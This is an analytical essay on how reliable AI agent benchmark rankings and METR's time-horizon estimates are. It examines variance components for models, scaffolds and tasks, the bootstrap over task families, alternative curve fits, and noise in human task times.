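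Two of the low figures are based on very little data. On USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, HAL has 13 models and two scaffolds but only 14 combinations, so just one model ran in both scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, which asks agents to fix bugs in real code, only two of the 24 models ran in both. One or two models are too few to show how scaffolds reorder the rest, so the estimates of 0.375 and 0.543 depend heavily on the prior. The last column of the table is more reliable here because it uses the sum of the model and model-by-scaffold components, which doesn't require separating them.

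*Model or Scaffold?* (2026), a study of coding agents, attributes 53% of the variance in ability across 166 evaluations to the model, 38% to the scaffold and 9% to the particular pairing. But 93 models appeared in only one scaffold and 39 scaffolds had only one model, so the prior largely determined the split. In a better-connected subset, where every model ran in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold had at least two models, the shares changed to 81%, 14% and 5%. Fifteen comparisons tested the same two models in the same two scaffolds. The models' order reversed between scaffolds in two of them, both times with a small gap.

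These percentages leave out tasks and run noise, so they can't be compared with the shares in the table, although the ratio that matters for ranking models can. In the connected subset, σ²_M is 5.11 and σ²_MA is 0.31, which gives a reliability of 0.94 for a model tested in one scaffold on unlimited tasks. Model rankings probably change less between scaffolds than the HAL figure for SWE-bench suggests, at least for coding agents.

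Score levels depend on the scaffold even more than rankings do, because a scaffold that helps every model equally raises all the scores without changing the ranking. On CORE-Bench Hard, the scaffold's main effect accounts for 18% of the variance. A single-scaffold result has a reliability of 0.83 for a model's rank, but about 0.35 for its score level, where the scaffold's main effect and task difficulty also count as error. Almost all of this drop comes from the scaffold rather than the 45 tasks. In their own analysis of raw scores, Hardy and colleagues concluded that HAL has too little signal for any reliable absolute scoring.

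Adjacent models on a leaderboard may still be indistinguishable. With 50 tasks, one run per task and a shared scaffold, the pooled HAL variance components give a standard error of 0.40 log-odds for the gap between two models, or about ten percentage points near a 50% pass rate. Hardy and colleagues found that for many pairs of adjacent models, the probability that the higher-ranked one was really better was close to one half.

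### Interaction or run noise

The model-by-task shares in the table range from 2% to 12%, but they depend on the method. Hardy and colleagues also tried distance components, a technique that uses the distances between results and assumes nothing about their distribution. With this technique, the model-by-task interaction accounted for 40% to 57% of the dispersion on individual benchmarks. These figures are best read as upper bounds, because the technique in this form has no separate term for noise and so includes unexplained variation in the interactions.

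HAL rarely runs a system on the same task more than once, so its data cannot settle the question. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) did repeat tasks, and measured the intraclass correlation, the share of variance in one model's results that comes from stable differences between tasks. On GAIA it ranged from 0.304 to 0.774, depending on the model. The remaining 23% to 70% of the variance came from differences between runs. Hardy and colleagues' variance components for GAIA imply a value of about 0.61 on the log-odds scale, which is within the measured range, although the two scales do not correspond exactly.

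A LessWrong post, *Terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, reanalysed 52,104 runs from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The intraclass correlations were between 0.5 and 0.8, so the agents were fairly consistent across repeated runs of a task, but there were too few tasks to statistically distinguish many neighbouring ranks. Treating all the runs as independent hides this by making the confidence intervals half as wide as they should be. The design-effect formula gives the same error for five to seven runs per task at those correlations.

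The task sample does limit how well the Terminal-Bench leaderboard can compare entries. Each entry is a system that combines a model with a scaffold. These systems are often close in ability, and comparing neighbours is much harder than ordering the whole pool. Scores also varied with the scaffold, and those for Claude Opus 4.5 spanned 15 percentage points across four scaffolds.

### From 3% to 45%

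Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion about models in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They ran three models in two scaffolds on tasks from eight scientific domains, such as molecular simulation, identifying ions in solution and planning the synthesis of a compound. The study covers more than 25,000 runs.

The researchers first used separate question sets for each domain to estimate every model's knowledge and reasoning ability there. They then used these estimates, along with the domain, difficulty level, task, scaffold and length of the tool descriptions, to predict success on the agent tasks. In the best-fitting version, model identity accounted for 45.2% of the explained variance (90% interval 41.4% to 48.8%), the combination of domain and difficulty level for 32.5%, and individual tasks for 20.7%. The scaffold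 and the tool descriptions together accounted for less than 2%.

"Explained variance" excludes run noise, but this exclusion accounts for little of the contrast with HAL. Removing the residual from the pooled HAL analysis raises the models' share only from 3.1% to 3.8%.

The definition of a model's contribution matters more. Ríos-García and colleagues let ability differ between domains, so a model's strength in chemistry and its weakness in circuits both count toward the model share. In HAL's terms, this treats much of the interaction as signal. Counting the model-by-benchmark and model-by-task components toward the model share would raise HAL's figure from 3.8% to about 10%.

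Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the models. The three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, performed very differently. On circuit inference, where the agent works out a hidden network of resistors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 73% in both scaffolds and GPT-4o scored zero in both. Model abilities in HAL would need a standard deviation of about 3.6 log-odds, instead of 0.78, to reach a 45% share with everything else unchanged.

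The scaffold's tiny share is also misleading. None of the eight statistical models that Ríos-García and colleagues compared has a term for a scaffold suiting one AI model better than another, but their published scores show that this happened. The next table gives those scores in per cent, averaged with equal weight over the 17 combinations of domain and difficulty level. In the ReAct scaffold, the AI model writes its reasoning and tool calls as one stream of text. In the other scaffold, it returns tool calls in a fixed structure.

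| Model | ReAct | Structured tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53 | 49 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4 | 32 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads with both scaffolds, but second and third place swap. In the task of placing a molecule on a catalyst surface, GPT-OSS-120B went from 0% to 100% when the scaffold changed, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 100% both times. A model that assumes the scaffold affects every AI system by the same amount will miss most of this variation. The study is good evidence that large differences between AI systems persist when the scaffold changes, but weak evidence that scaffolds hardly matter.

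The choice of scale can also change a factor's share of the variance severalfold. On SciCode, a set of research programming problems, every model in HAL scored below 10%. Differences near zero are small on the raw scale, and the ordinary linear method attributes 1.0% of the variance to models. On the log-odds scale, going from 1% to 2% counts for about as much as going from 50% to 67%, and the Bayesian logistic method attributes 5.7% to models. Across all nine benchmarks, the choice hardly affects the model share, which is 2.6% with the linear method and 3.2% with the logistic one. The scale therefore explains differences between benchmarks better than it explains the gap between 3% and 45%.

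*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) decomposes the variance in whole-benchmark scores, so its percentages refer to averages instead of single runs. It covers more than 4,000 language models on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks openly available models. These benchmarks are mostly question-and-answer tests, not agent tasks. The benchmark accounted for 43% of the variance, because some benchmarks are harder than others. The contributor who submitted the model accounted for about 9%, the model's architecture for 4% and its type of post-training for 2%. The residual was 15%.

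None of these components gives the share of variance due to individual models. The contributor component, for example, covers differences in data and training recipes between the groups that submitted models. *AI Cartography* also can't show how much the choice of questions matters, because averaging over each benchmark's hundreds or thousands of questions removes most of that variation before the decomposition begins.

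### Specialisation or capability

In the invented example, the interaction accounts for 15% of the variance and differences between agents account for 3%. The ratio of standard deviations is √5, so on a single task an agent's particular strengths and weaknesses typically matter about 2.2 times as much as its overall ability. A ranking on one task therefore reflects specialisation more than capability, but the same isn't necessarily true of a leaderboard that covers many tasks.

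A leaderboard, however, reports averages over tasks. With 100 tasks, the contribution of the model-by-task interaction shrinks from 15 to 0.15, so overall ability contributes 20 times as much variance to the ranking as specialisation in particular tasks. In the pooled HAL results, the two are closer even before averaging, with standard deviations of 0.78 log-odds for models and 0.88 for the interaction.

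Specialisation in a whole kind of task is another matter, because it does not cancel within one benchmark. A model that is especially good at web browsing has an advantage on every web-browsing task. The pooled HAL components show how much this matters. Suppose each model runs in one scaffold on a single benchmark with unlimited tasks. The variance in the models' average scores, on the log-odds scale, would then divide as follows:

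| Source of differences between models | Variance component | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ability across benchmarks and scaffolds | 0.61 | 46% |
| Strength on this benchmark | 0.27 | 21% |
| Fit with this scaffold | 0.13 | 10% |
| Fit with this scaffold on this benchmark only | 0.30 | 23% |

On these estimates, slightly less than half of the difference between models on one benchmark reflects an ability that carries over to other benchmarks and scaffolds. The slogan is wrong about performance on tasks like those in the benchmark, provided there are enough tasks and the scaffold stays the same. It is about half right when someone cites one benchmark as evidence of general agentic ability. The three smaller components are uncertain, and the first may be low because HAL contains many models of similar strength.

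Comparisons across benchmarks support the existence of a general ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis, which looks for patterns in how models' scores vary together across benchmarks. It found one large component and a second barely larger than random data would produce. Models that scored high on the second component did well on agentic tasks but poorly on vision and mathematics. *AI Cartography* also found a strong general factor, which correlated closely with model size.

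In *AI Cartography*, the overall order of the leaderboard reflected general ability much better than the top ranks did. When the paper re-ranked its models by general ability, with statistical controls for size, contributor and post-training, the new order had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the published one. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% did. Charts of frontier progress depend on these leading models.

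### Why the components do not give a trend

Hardy and colleagues treat their 54 models as draws from a single population and do not use release dates. If newer models are better, that improvement is counted in the model component along with every other difference between models. The 0.78 could therefore come from steady progress over time or from differences among models released in the same month.

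Task sampling affects the slope through σ_c, the spread across tasks in how fast models are improving. A decomposition without dates counts this spread as part of the model-by-task interaction, so a task on which newer models have pulled ahead unusually fast looks the same as one that happens to suit a few strong models.

The interaction does set an upper limit on σ_c. In the earlier example of ten models spaced evenly over two years, the release dates have a standard deviation of 0.64 years. If the whole interaction of 0.88 came from tasks being mastered at different speeds, σ_c would be 0.88/0.64, or about 1.4, compared with the 0.8 assumed in the example. With 50 tasks, task sampling could therefore contribute anything from zero to three times the assumed amount to the variance of the slope. At the upper limit, newer models would do worse than older ones on more than one task in five,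 which is hard to believe, but the HAL components alone do not rule it out.

Scaffolds can also distort trends, because developers improve them over time. An evaluator who tests each new model in the best scaffold available will count some of that improvement as progress by the model. In the pooled HAL analysis, scaffolds have a standard deviation of 0.79 log-odds, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 1.74. At METR's pace, with β at 0.6, one standard deviation equals about nine months of progress. Adding tasks would not reveal the error, since a better scaffold can help on most of them.

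*AI Cartography* does estimate a slope, but against model size instead of time. It measures how much scores rise with a tenfold increase in parameters, and how much that gain varies with the benchmark, contributor, architecture and post-training. On raw scores, the slope's reliability was 0.53, which means that the variation in the gain between settings was almost as large as the average gain. Benchmarks were the largest source, with 30% of the variation, so the gain on a particular benchmark typically differs from the average gain by about half of that average.

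The reliability of the slope was 0.97 for the general factor. This figure is not directly comparable with the lower one because it describes an ability common to all six benchmarks, estimated after statistical controls and over repeated random selections of their questions. Still, the two figures suggest that swapping questions within the same benchmarks hardly changes how fast general ability appears to grow, while moving from one benchmark to another can change the apparent rate a great deal. Some of the variation between benchmarks may also come from the raw scale, which flattens growth on tests that are very hard or nearly solved. Testing whether the same holds for growth over time would require data in which models released over several years attempted the same tasks.

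## Resampling the tasks behind METR's time horizons

METR's time-horizon data come close to meeting that requirement. Models released since March 2023 have attempted the same 228 tasks, which make up the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, and METR publishes the result of each run. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of these data, counts 24,008 runs. Those runs still cover only 228 tasks, and METR's error bars are mainly meant to estimate how much the results would change with a different set of 228.

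### What the suite contains

The tasks come from three collections. METR has published some tasks and keeps the rest private so that developers cannot train on them.

| Collection | Tasks | Human time | Typical content | Public tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps, such as choosing the right file | 1 |
| HCAST | 157 | About 1 minute to 30 hours | Software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity, general reasoning | 28 |
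| RE-Bench | 5 | 8 hours each | Machine learning research, such as repairing a damaged language model | 5 |

METR's suite has few long tasks. METR counts 31 that take people eight hours or more, but it has timed people on only five of them, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five tasks in the suite take 16 hours or more. None takes longer than 30 hours.

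The 79 task families contain between one and 20 tasks each. In one family, for example, the tasks are to create crossword puzzles of different sizes. The 66 SWAA tasks belong to five families, and the other 74 families contain the 162 longer tasks.

### How the bootstrap works

METR cannot draw a fresh set of tasks from the universe of software work, so it uses a bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing one. For each model, the procedure is as follows:

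1. Draw 79 families at random from the 79 in the suite, with replacement. Some families appear several times, and on average 37% do not appear at all.
2. Within each drawn family, draw tasks with replacement.
3. Within each drawn task, draw the model's attempts with replacement. There are typically eight.
4. Recalculate the task weights. A task from a family of k tasks has weight 1/√k, so a family of 20 counts about 4.5 times as much as a family of one, instead of 20 times as much.
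5. Fit the success curve to the resampled results and record the 50% time horizon.

Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times in 2025. The range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons is the confidence interval.

Drawing families first stops the bootstrap from treating related tasks as independent evidence, which would make the interval too narrow. The later draws within families make the interval slightly too wide, because resampling whole families already reproduces the variation among their tasks, and drawing those tasks again counts part of it twice. With 2.9 tasks in every family and a correlation of 0.5 within each family, the interval would be about 8% too wide.

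Most of the interval's width comes from the choice of tasks, and a smaller part comes from luck in individual runs. When METR changed its testing software, it ran five models on the original 170 tasks with both the old and new software. The two estimates for a model typically differed by a factor of about 1.3, which includes the effect of the software change as well as chance, whereas the confidence intervals usually extend by a factor of two in each direction.

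### How wide the intervals are

The next table gives METR's estimates for six models. The first four estimates date from January 2026, before METR corrected a fitting error that had raised recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The last two columns show how far each interval extends below and above the estimate.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Factor below | Factor above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
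| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | About 5 to 66 hours | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 1.9 | 3.4 |

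In March 2026 METR judged the task distribution to be the most important source of uncertainty in its time horizon estimates, ahead of the choice of success curve and the noise in human completion times. This uncertainty is often a factor of two in both directions. The suite covers lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, which is over 16 doublings, and averages about 14 tasks per doubling. Tasks of the same length also differ in topic and messiness. If cybersecurity puzzles happen to be common among the two-hour tasks, a model's skill at them strongly affects whether its horizon reaches two hours.

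The upper limits for the last two models are much further from the estimates because few tasks are hard enough to make these models fail. If the five tasks of 16 hours or more were each the only task in their family, a resample would contain five of them on average, but about one resample in nine would contain two or fewer. With few failures on long tasks, the fitted curve falls slowly and crosses 50% at a very long task length. Both upper limits are beyond the longest task in the suite, so they depend on the curve's assumed shape where there is no data. This may be why Mythos Preview has a lower upper limit than Opus 4.6 despite its longer estimated horizon.

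Adding long tasks helps reduce the uncertainty. When METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit on Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

Thomas Kwa, the first author of the 2025 paper, has warned against reading the point estimates too closely. METR first estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In METR's January note on the limits of the measure, Kwa said he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

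### Five tasks that moved a horizon by hours

A check on the public tasks shows how this uncertainty arises. About 15% of the suite is public, and a model might do well on those tasks because it saw them in training, so METR recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks. For most models the 50% horizon changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but for Opus 4.6 it fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

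METR traced the drop by comparing Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 on the six public tasks that Opus 4.5 did not always pass.

| Public task | Opus 4.5 pass rate | Opus 4.6 pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| HCAST: answer a question from local documents | 0% | 0% |
| HCAST: work out a hidden formula | 0% | 83% |
| RE-Bench: train a small model to chat | 0% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: use a weaker model to solve programming-contest problems | 25% | 100% |
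| RE-Bench: predict the best model size for a training budget | 25% | 86% |
| RE-Bench: repair a model with scrambled embeddings | 50% | 100% |

Almost all of the drop came from the RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and METR found no sign in its own simple checks that the model had memorised them. The goal in RE-Bench tasks is to get the best possible score on some measure, such as a model's error or a program's speed, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at this kind of optimisation in general. METR concluded that the case probably illustrates how much a few tasks can affect a time horizon.

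On that reading, whether the time horizon is 12 hours or 7 depends on how much optimisation work belongs in the suite. The lower figure is still inside the published bootstrap interval of 5 to 66 hours, so a change this large was within the stated uncertainty.

However, the bootstrap rarely makes this change. METR's task names put each of the five RE-Bench tasks in its own family, so only about one resample in 175 omits all five. If a model's results on the five rise and fall together because they all involve optimisation, they should count as something closer to one large family, and treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow. The same problem could arise with any skill shared by several families, and to correct it METR would have to decide which families are related.

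### From one model to a trend

METR resamples the tasks separately for each model. This is correct for a single model's interval, which depends only on how that model's results vary from task to task. A comparison between models also depends on whether the errors in their estimates go in the same direction.

Suppose two horizons are each uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Their ratio would be uncertain by a factor of 2.7 if the errors were independent, but would have no error if an easy sample of tasks raised both horizons by the same factor. To measure the ratio's actual uncertainty, an evaluator has to resample the tasks repeatedly, each time calculating both horizons from the same set and recording their ratio.

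Kwa and colleagues are confident in the trend because, they say, the errors in different models' horizons are highly correlated. In their data, the correlation seems more moderate. Two models' success rates across tasks have an average correlation of about 0.7, but much of this is because all models do better on short tasks, which the curve already takes into account. After allowing for task length and each model's horizon, the average correlation was 0.38. With that value, the ratio of two horizons is uncertain by a factor of about 2.2, only modestly better than 2.7. Kwa is more cautious in his January note than in the paper, describing the errors in comparisons between models as "a bit smaller".

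For a trend, positive correlation can even make the error larger. Take five early models and five late ones, and let each horizon have a standard error of half a doubling. The measured growth is the gap between the two group averages. Its standard error would be:

- 0.32 doublings if all ten errors were independent
- zero if all ten models shared the same error
- 0.71 doublings if the models within each group shared the same error, but the two groups' errors were unrelated.

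The last case is an exaggerated version of METR's long-run trend, since the horizons of GPT-2 and the recent models depend on almost entirely different tasks. Seven of the 12 frontier models in the 2025 paper date from 2024 or 2025, and their horizons depend heavily on the same few long tasks. If those tasks were unusually easy, all seven horizons would be too high, which would make the trend line steeper. Resampling tasks separately for each model would miss this, because errors in the recent horizons would then tend to cancel out.

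METR's written descriptions do not make clear which method it uses for the doubling time. The March note describes separate resampling only for the models' own intervals. Kwa and colleagues report a doubling time of 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. They say the interval comes from the same three-level bootstrap, but do not say whether all the models share each draw.

The models probably shared each draw, judging by the width of that interval. With the 12 models' release dates and an independent error of a factor of two for each horizon, the interval would be about 191 to 227 days, half the published width. Independent errors could explain the published width only if GPT-2's horizon were uncertain by a factor of about nine in each direction. A similar calculation for the trend since 2023 gives 114 to 154 days, which is too close to METR's published 107 to 161 to tell the methods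 apart.

### The sensitivity analysis of 2025

Kwa and colleagues cared more about the slope of the trend than about any one horizon because long-range forecasts depend mostly on the slope. As an example, they started from OpenAI's o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes, and estimated when models would reach one month of work, or 167 hours. Halving every horizon would delay that date by about seven months, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by nearly five years.

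METR tested its forecast of when AI will reach a one-month time horizon by varying one part of the analysis at a time, with 10,000 random variations of each. It resampled the tasks, the runs and the models, changed the weights and other settings of the curve fit, and multiplied the task lengths by random timing errors. The central forecast was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. METR gave little probability to a doubling time much longer than eight months.

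The choice of tasks had a noticeable but limited effect. Reaching 167 hours from o3's horizon of 110 minutes takes 6.5 doublings. The bootstrap interval runs from 166 to 240 days per doubling, which shifts the date by about 16 months. Kwa and colleagues believed that most of the uncertainty came from future changes to the trend and from differences between their tasks and ordinary work.

They also repeated the analysis without the RE-Bench tasks and reported that their results were largely robust to this and similar changes. At the time, most models failed nearly all of those tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 4% of its attempts, and o3, the best performer, passed 40%. A year later, Opus 4.6 passed almost all of its attempts, and RE-Bench accounted for hours of its estimated horizon. The 2025 robustness checks therefore don't show that the 2026 estimates are robust.

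### The complaint about too few tasks

In December 2025 a pseudonymous LessWrong user, shash42, published *How to game the METR plot*, the best-known criticism of the suite's size. METR's chart showed frontier models' time horizons rising through the range of one to four hours during 2025, but the suite then had only 14 tasks of that length.

The post's main example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours. Its estimated horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training its models on this dangerous skill. Since descriptions of the tasks are public, a company could also raise its score, deliberately or not, by training on cybersecurity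 and machine learning problems.

If the suite has n tasks for every doubling in task length, with equal weights and a fixed slope, passing one more task adds about 1/n of a doubling to the horizon. Fourteen tasks between one and four hours make seven per doubling, so one extra pass raises the horizon by about 10% and three raise it by about 35%. The effect can be larger near the end of the suite, where a few results also change the slope of the curve. Many gaps between successive models are no bigger than these effects. In the January note, Kwa accepts the point and advises readers not to care whether a new model is just below the frontier or 10 or 20% above it.

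METR staff who replied to the post disputed parts of it, including the suggestion that the choice of a logistic curve produces the exponential trend. But they largely agreed with it about the number of tasks. Kwa put the limited number and distribution of tasks near the top of the list of reasons people overrate time horizons. According to the January note, METR had preferred a small number of good tasks to a large number of poor ones. Kwa thought the suite's size was originally adequate but was becoming a problem, because it had too few tasks longer than two hours.

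Another reply was that the evidence for exponential growth comes from the six-year trend and similar trends on other benchmarks, and does not depend on 14 tasks. One reader objected that the AI industry has changed so much that the six-year trend is a poor guide to the next few years, and that people need a good measure of recent growth.

The same error matters much more over a short period. Between GPT-2 and o3 the horizon doubled almost 12 times, so an error of one doubling at one end changes the measured growth by less than a tenth. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.5 in November, the horizon grew from 59 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes, or 2.3 doublings, so the same error would be nearly half of the growth. The shortage of long tasks is therefore a strong reason to doubt precise claims about how fast models improved during 2025, but only a weak reason to doubt that a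 long-run trend exists.

The enlarged suite has only postponed the problem. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as already nearly saturated. Critics soon pointed out that Opus 4.6 was passing 98% of the 82 tasks shorter than four minutes, which is almost no help in estimating a horizon of many hours. They asked why METR did not simply pay for more long tasks. METR staff answered that money was not the only obstacle. Collecting even the incomplete set of human times had taken several researcher-years, and one new set of long tasks was partly saturated before it was finished. They also defended the comparisons between models because most of the uncertainty comes from the tasks, which the models share, but the correlation of 0.38 only partly supports this defence.

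### Tasks that no resample contains

The bootstrap varies how often each task in METR's suite appears, but it adds no new tasks. A kind of work with no tasks in the suite is therefore missing from all 10,000 resamples, and the width of the interval does not reflect any uncertainty from leaving it out.

The original suite had few or no tasks of several kinds. A program scored every task, which ruled out work whose quality is a matter of judgement. No task required the AI to use a mouse or to cooperate or compete with other autonomous agents. The environments usually changed only when the AI acted on them, and few tasks penalised a single mistake.

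Kwa and colleagues tried to measure this distance from ordinary work by scoring their HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as a changing environment or a limited resource that the AI cannot replace. The tasks averaged 3.2, and none scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each additional point lowered the models' success rate by about eight percentage points, after allowing for task length. Resampling can vary the mix of tasks scoring 8 or below, but it provides no evidence about messier ones.

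The way METR chooses its tasks is also the same in every resample. Kwa explains in the note that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly writes tasks that current models can't do but might be able to do within a year or two. If this favours skills that are about to improve quickly, the trend will be too steep in every resample. The bootstrap also treats each task's length as exact, including the lengths of the 26 long tasks that no human has completed under timed conditions.

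These gaps matter more as horizons grow. All of METR's tasks are self-contained, which is often realistic for an hour of programming, but most projects that take a person months involve working with other people. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone, or only with the feedback a manager would normally give. The suite has no tasks with repeated human feedback, so Kwa concludes that the question has no right answer.

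## Refitting the same task data under other assumptions

The bootstrap varies METR's tasks and keeps the rest of the analysis fixed. Several researchers have instead kept the tasks and the recorded runs, and changed the success curve, the task lengths or the definition of the time horizon. Their results show which uncertainties would remain even if METR's 228 tasks were a perfect sample, and how much of the apparent task-sampling error comes from mismeasured tasks.

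### How human time translates into difficulty for AI

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and refitted the results of 26 models. Their simpler version is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − β·f(log₂ t)

Here a is the model's ability, t is the task's length, and f is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined cubic pieces. The data determine the shape of f, except that f cannot decrease as tasks get longer. All models share the same f and β. METR earlier tried a separate spline for each model, which predicted no better than a logistic curve. Nguyen and Fithian suspect that their result differs because the models share one spline.

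Their fuller version is an item-response model, a kind of statistical model from educational testing that estimates people's abilities and questions' difficulties together. Each task gets its own difficulty:

difficulty = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

All tasks in a family share the family effect, which replaces METR's rule of thumb for giving large families less weight. Another parameter lets a model's repeated runs on a task resemble one another more than the model's ability and the task's difficulty would predict. Such terms are needed because a logistic curve in task length alone predicts that all of a model's runs on a task will have the same result about 60% of the time, whereas in METR's data they did so 83% of the time.

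In the fitted version, f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Tasks that take people 25 minutes are therefore barely harder for AI than tasks that take people 3 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one requires much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

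Nguyen and Fithian tested both versions by repeatedly leaving out a fifth of the task families and predicting the results on them. Their baseline was a logistic curve with one slope for all models, which had beaten METR's standard curve on 11 of 12 measures. Both new versions beat this baseline on all 12. Much of the gain came from six GPT-4-era models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of their revised horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals, because those intervals come from a bootstrap that always fits the same kind of curve and so don't account for error in the curve's shape. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

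The flat stretch also magnifies task-sampling error, because where difficulty barely changes with length, a small error in a model's estimated ability causes a large change in its estimated horizon. The stretch could itself be an accident of the sample, since it rests on roughly 55 tasks if METR's tasks are spread evenly over the range of lengths. Leaving out whole families makes it less likely that one or two unusual families produced the stretch, but all the families come from the same suite.

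The trend holds up better than the individual horizons. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' abilities instead of their horizons and rescaled them to match METR's chart, the two series were almost identical (R² = 0.996). METR's line may therefore track growing ability well even where its values in minutes are wrong.

### Failures on easy tasks

The newest models' horizons are sensitive to a different assumption, that success is almost certain on very short tasks. A steep logistic curve predicts this, but models occasionally fail such tasks, and a few failures count heavily against a steep curve. These failures make the whole fitted curve shallower. For a model whose 50% horizon is near the length of the suite's longest tasks, this raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

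In its March note, METR demonstrated this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to passes. The altered record is strictly better than the real one, yet the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

METR then tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. One capped the success rate at 99.5% to allow for occasional slips. Others used curves with thicker tails, minimised squared errors, or averaged the results on tasks of similar length. Across the reasonable methods, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two, while most other models were less affected. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model gave the best predictions for left-out families, so giving each model its own slope seems to add more noise than information.

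Fitting a curve with only two parameters also makes estimates for easy tasks depend on results for hard ones, when the two should be separate. METR noted in January that improving on tasks a model passes about 20% of the time can lower its 80% horizon, because the improvement flattens the fitted curve. METR said a spline would be better.

Counting the tasks a model passes doesn't require choosing a curve to fit. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. These results make a very short horizon implausible, but they can't distinguish a horizon of 8 hours from one of 12.

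### Noise in the task lengths

The lengths of those long tasks are uncertain, since most are estimates. METR compared different people's times on the same task and estimated that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of the task's true length. For lengths that staff estimated without timing anyone, the factor is four.

Random errors of this size can make a model's horizon too long, because the tasks with the longest recorded lengths are disproportionately ones whose lengths METR has overestimated. A model that passes a task recorded as 20 hours may have passed a 10-hour one. As a simple check, METR capped every task length at eight hours. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10 to 15% and changed those of older models less.

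METR also used SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". The procedure for each model is:

1. Add extra random errors to the task lengths and refit the horizon, using 200 simulated data sets for each amount of extra noise.
2. Measure how quickly the average horizon rises as noise increases.
3. Extend that relationship backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise at all.

The last step extrapolates beyond the data. In the simulations, adding about as much noise as the task lengths already contain sometimes left Opus 4.6's horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. On average, the correction lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. It made little difference to models before Opus 4.5.

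The correction for noise overlaps with the choice of curve. The common-slope curve gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of roughly 8 hours 20 minutes, and SIMEX lowered that by only 6%. After the correction, the four methods for which SIMEX worked gave between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. Applying both a 35% reduction for the curve and a 36% reduction for noise would therefore count much of the same problem twice. Leaving out the public tasks as well lowers the four figures to a little over five hours, at the bottom of METR's bootstrap interval.

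When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in human times in the horizon estimates, the confidence intervals became 14% wider. That corresponds to 30% more variance, so if timing errors are independent of the other errors, they would account for a little under a quarter of the new total.

Even that figure does not fully separate timing error from task-sampling error, because METR's bootstrap already captures some timing error. If a task's recorded length is too short, the task looks unusually hard for its length, and it counts in the resampling like any other hard task. The size of this overlap depends on how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same recorded length. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated this spread with another item-response model. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for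 AI as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

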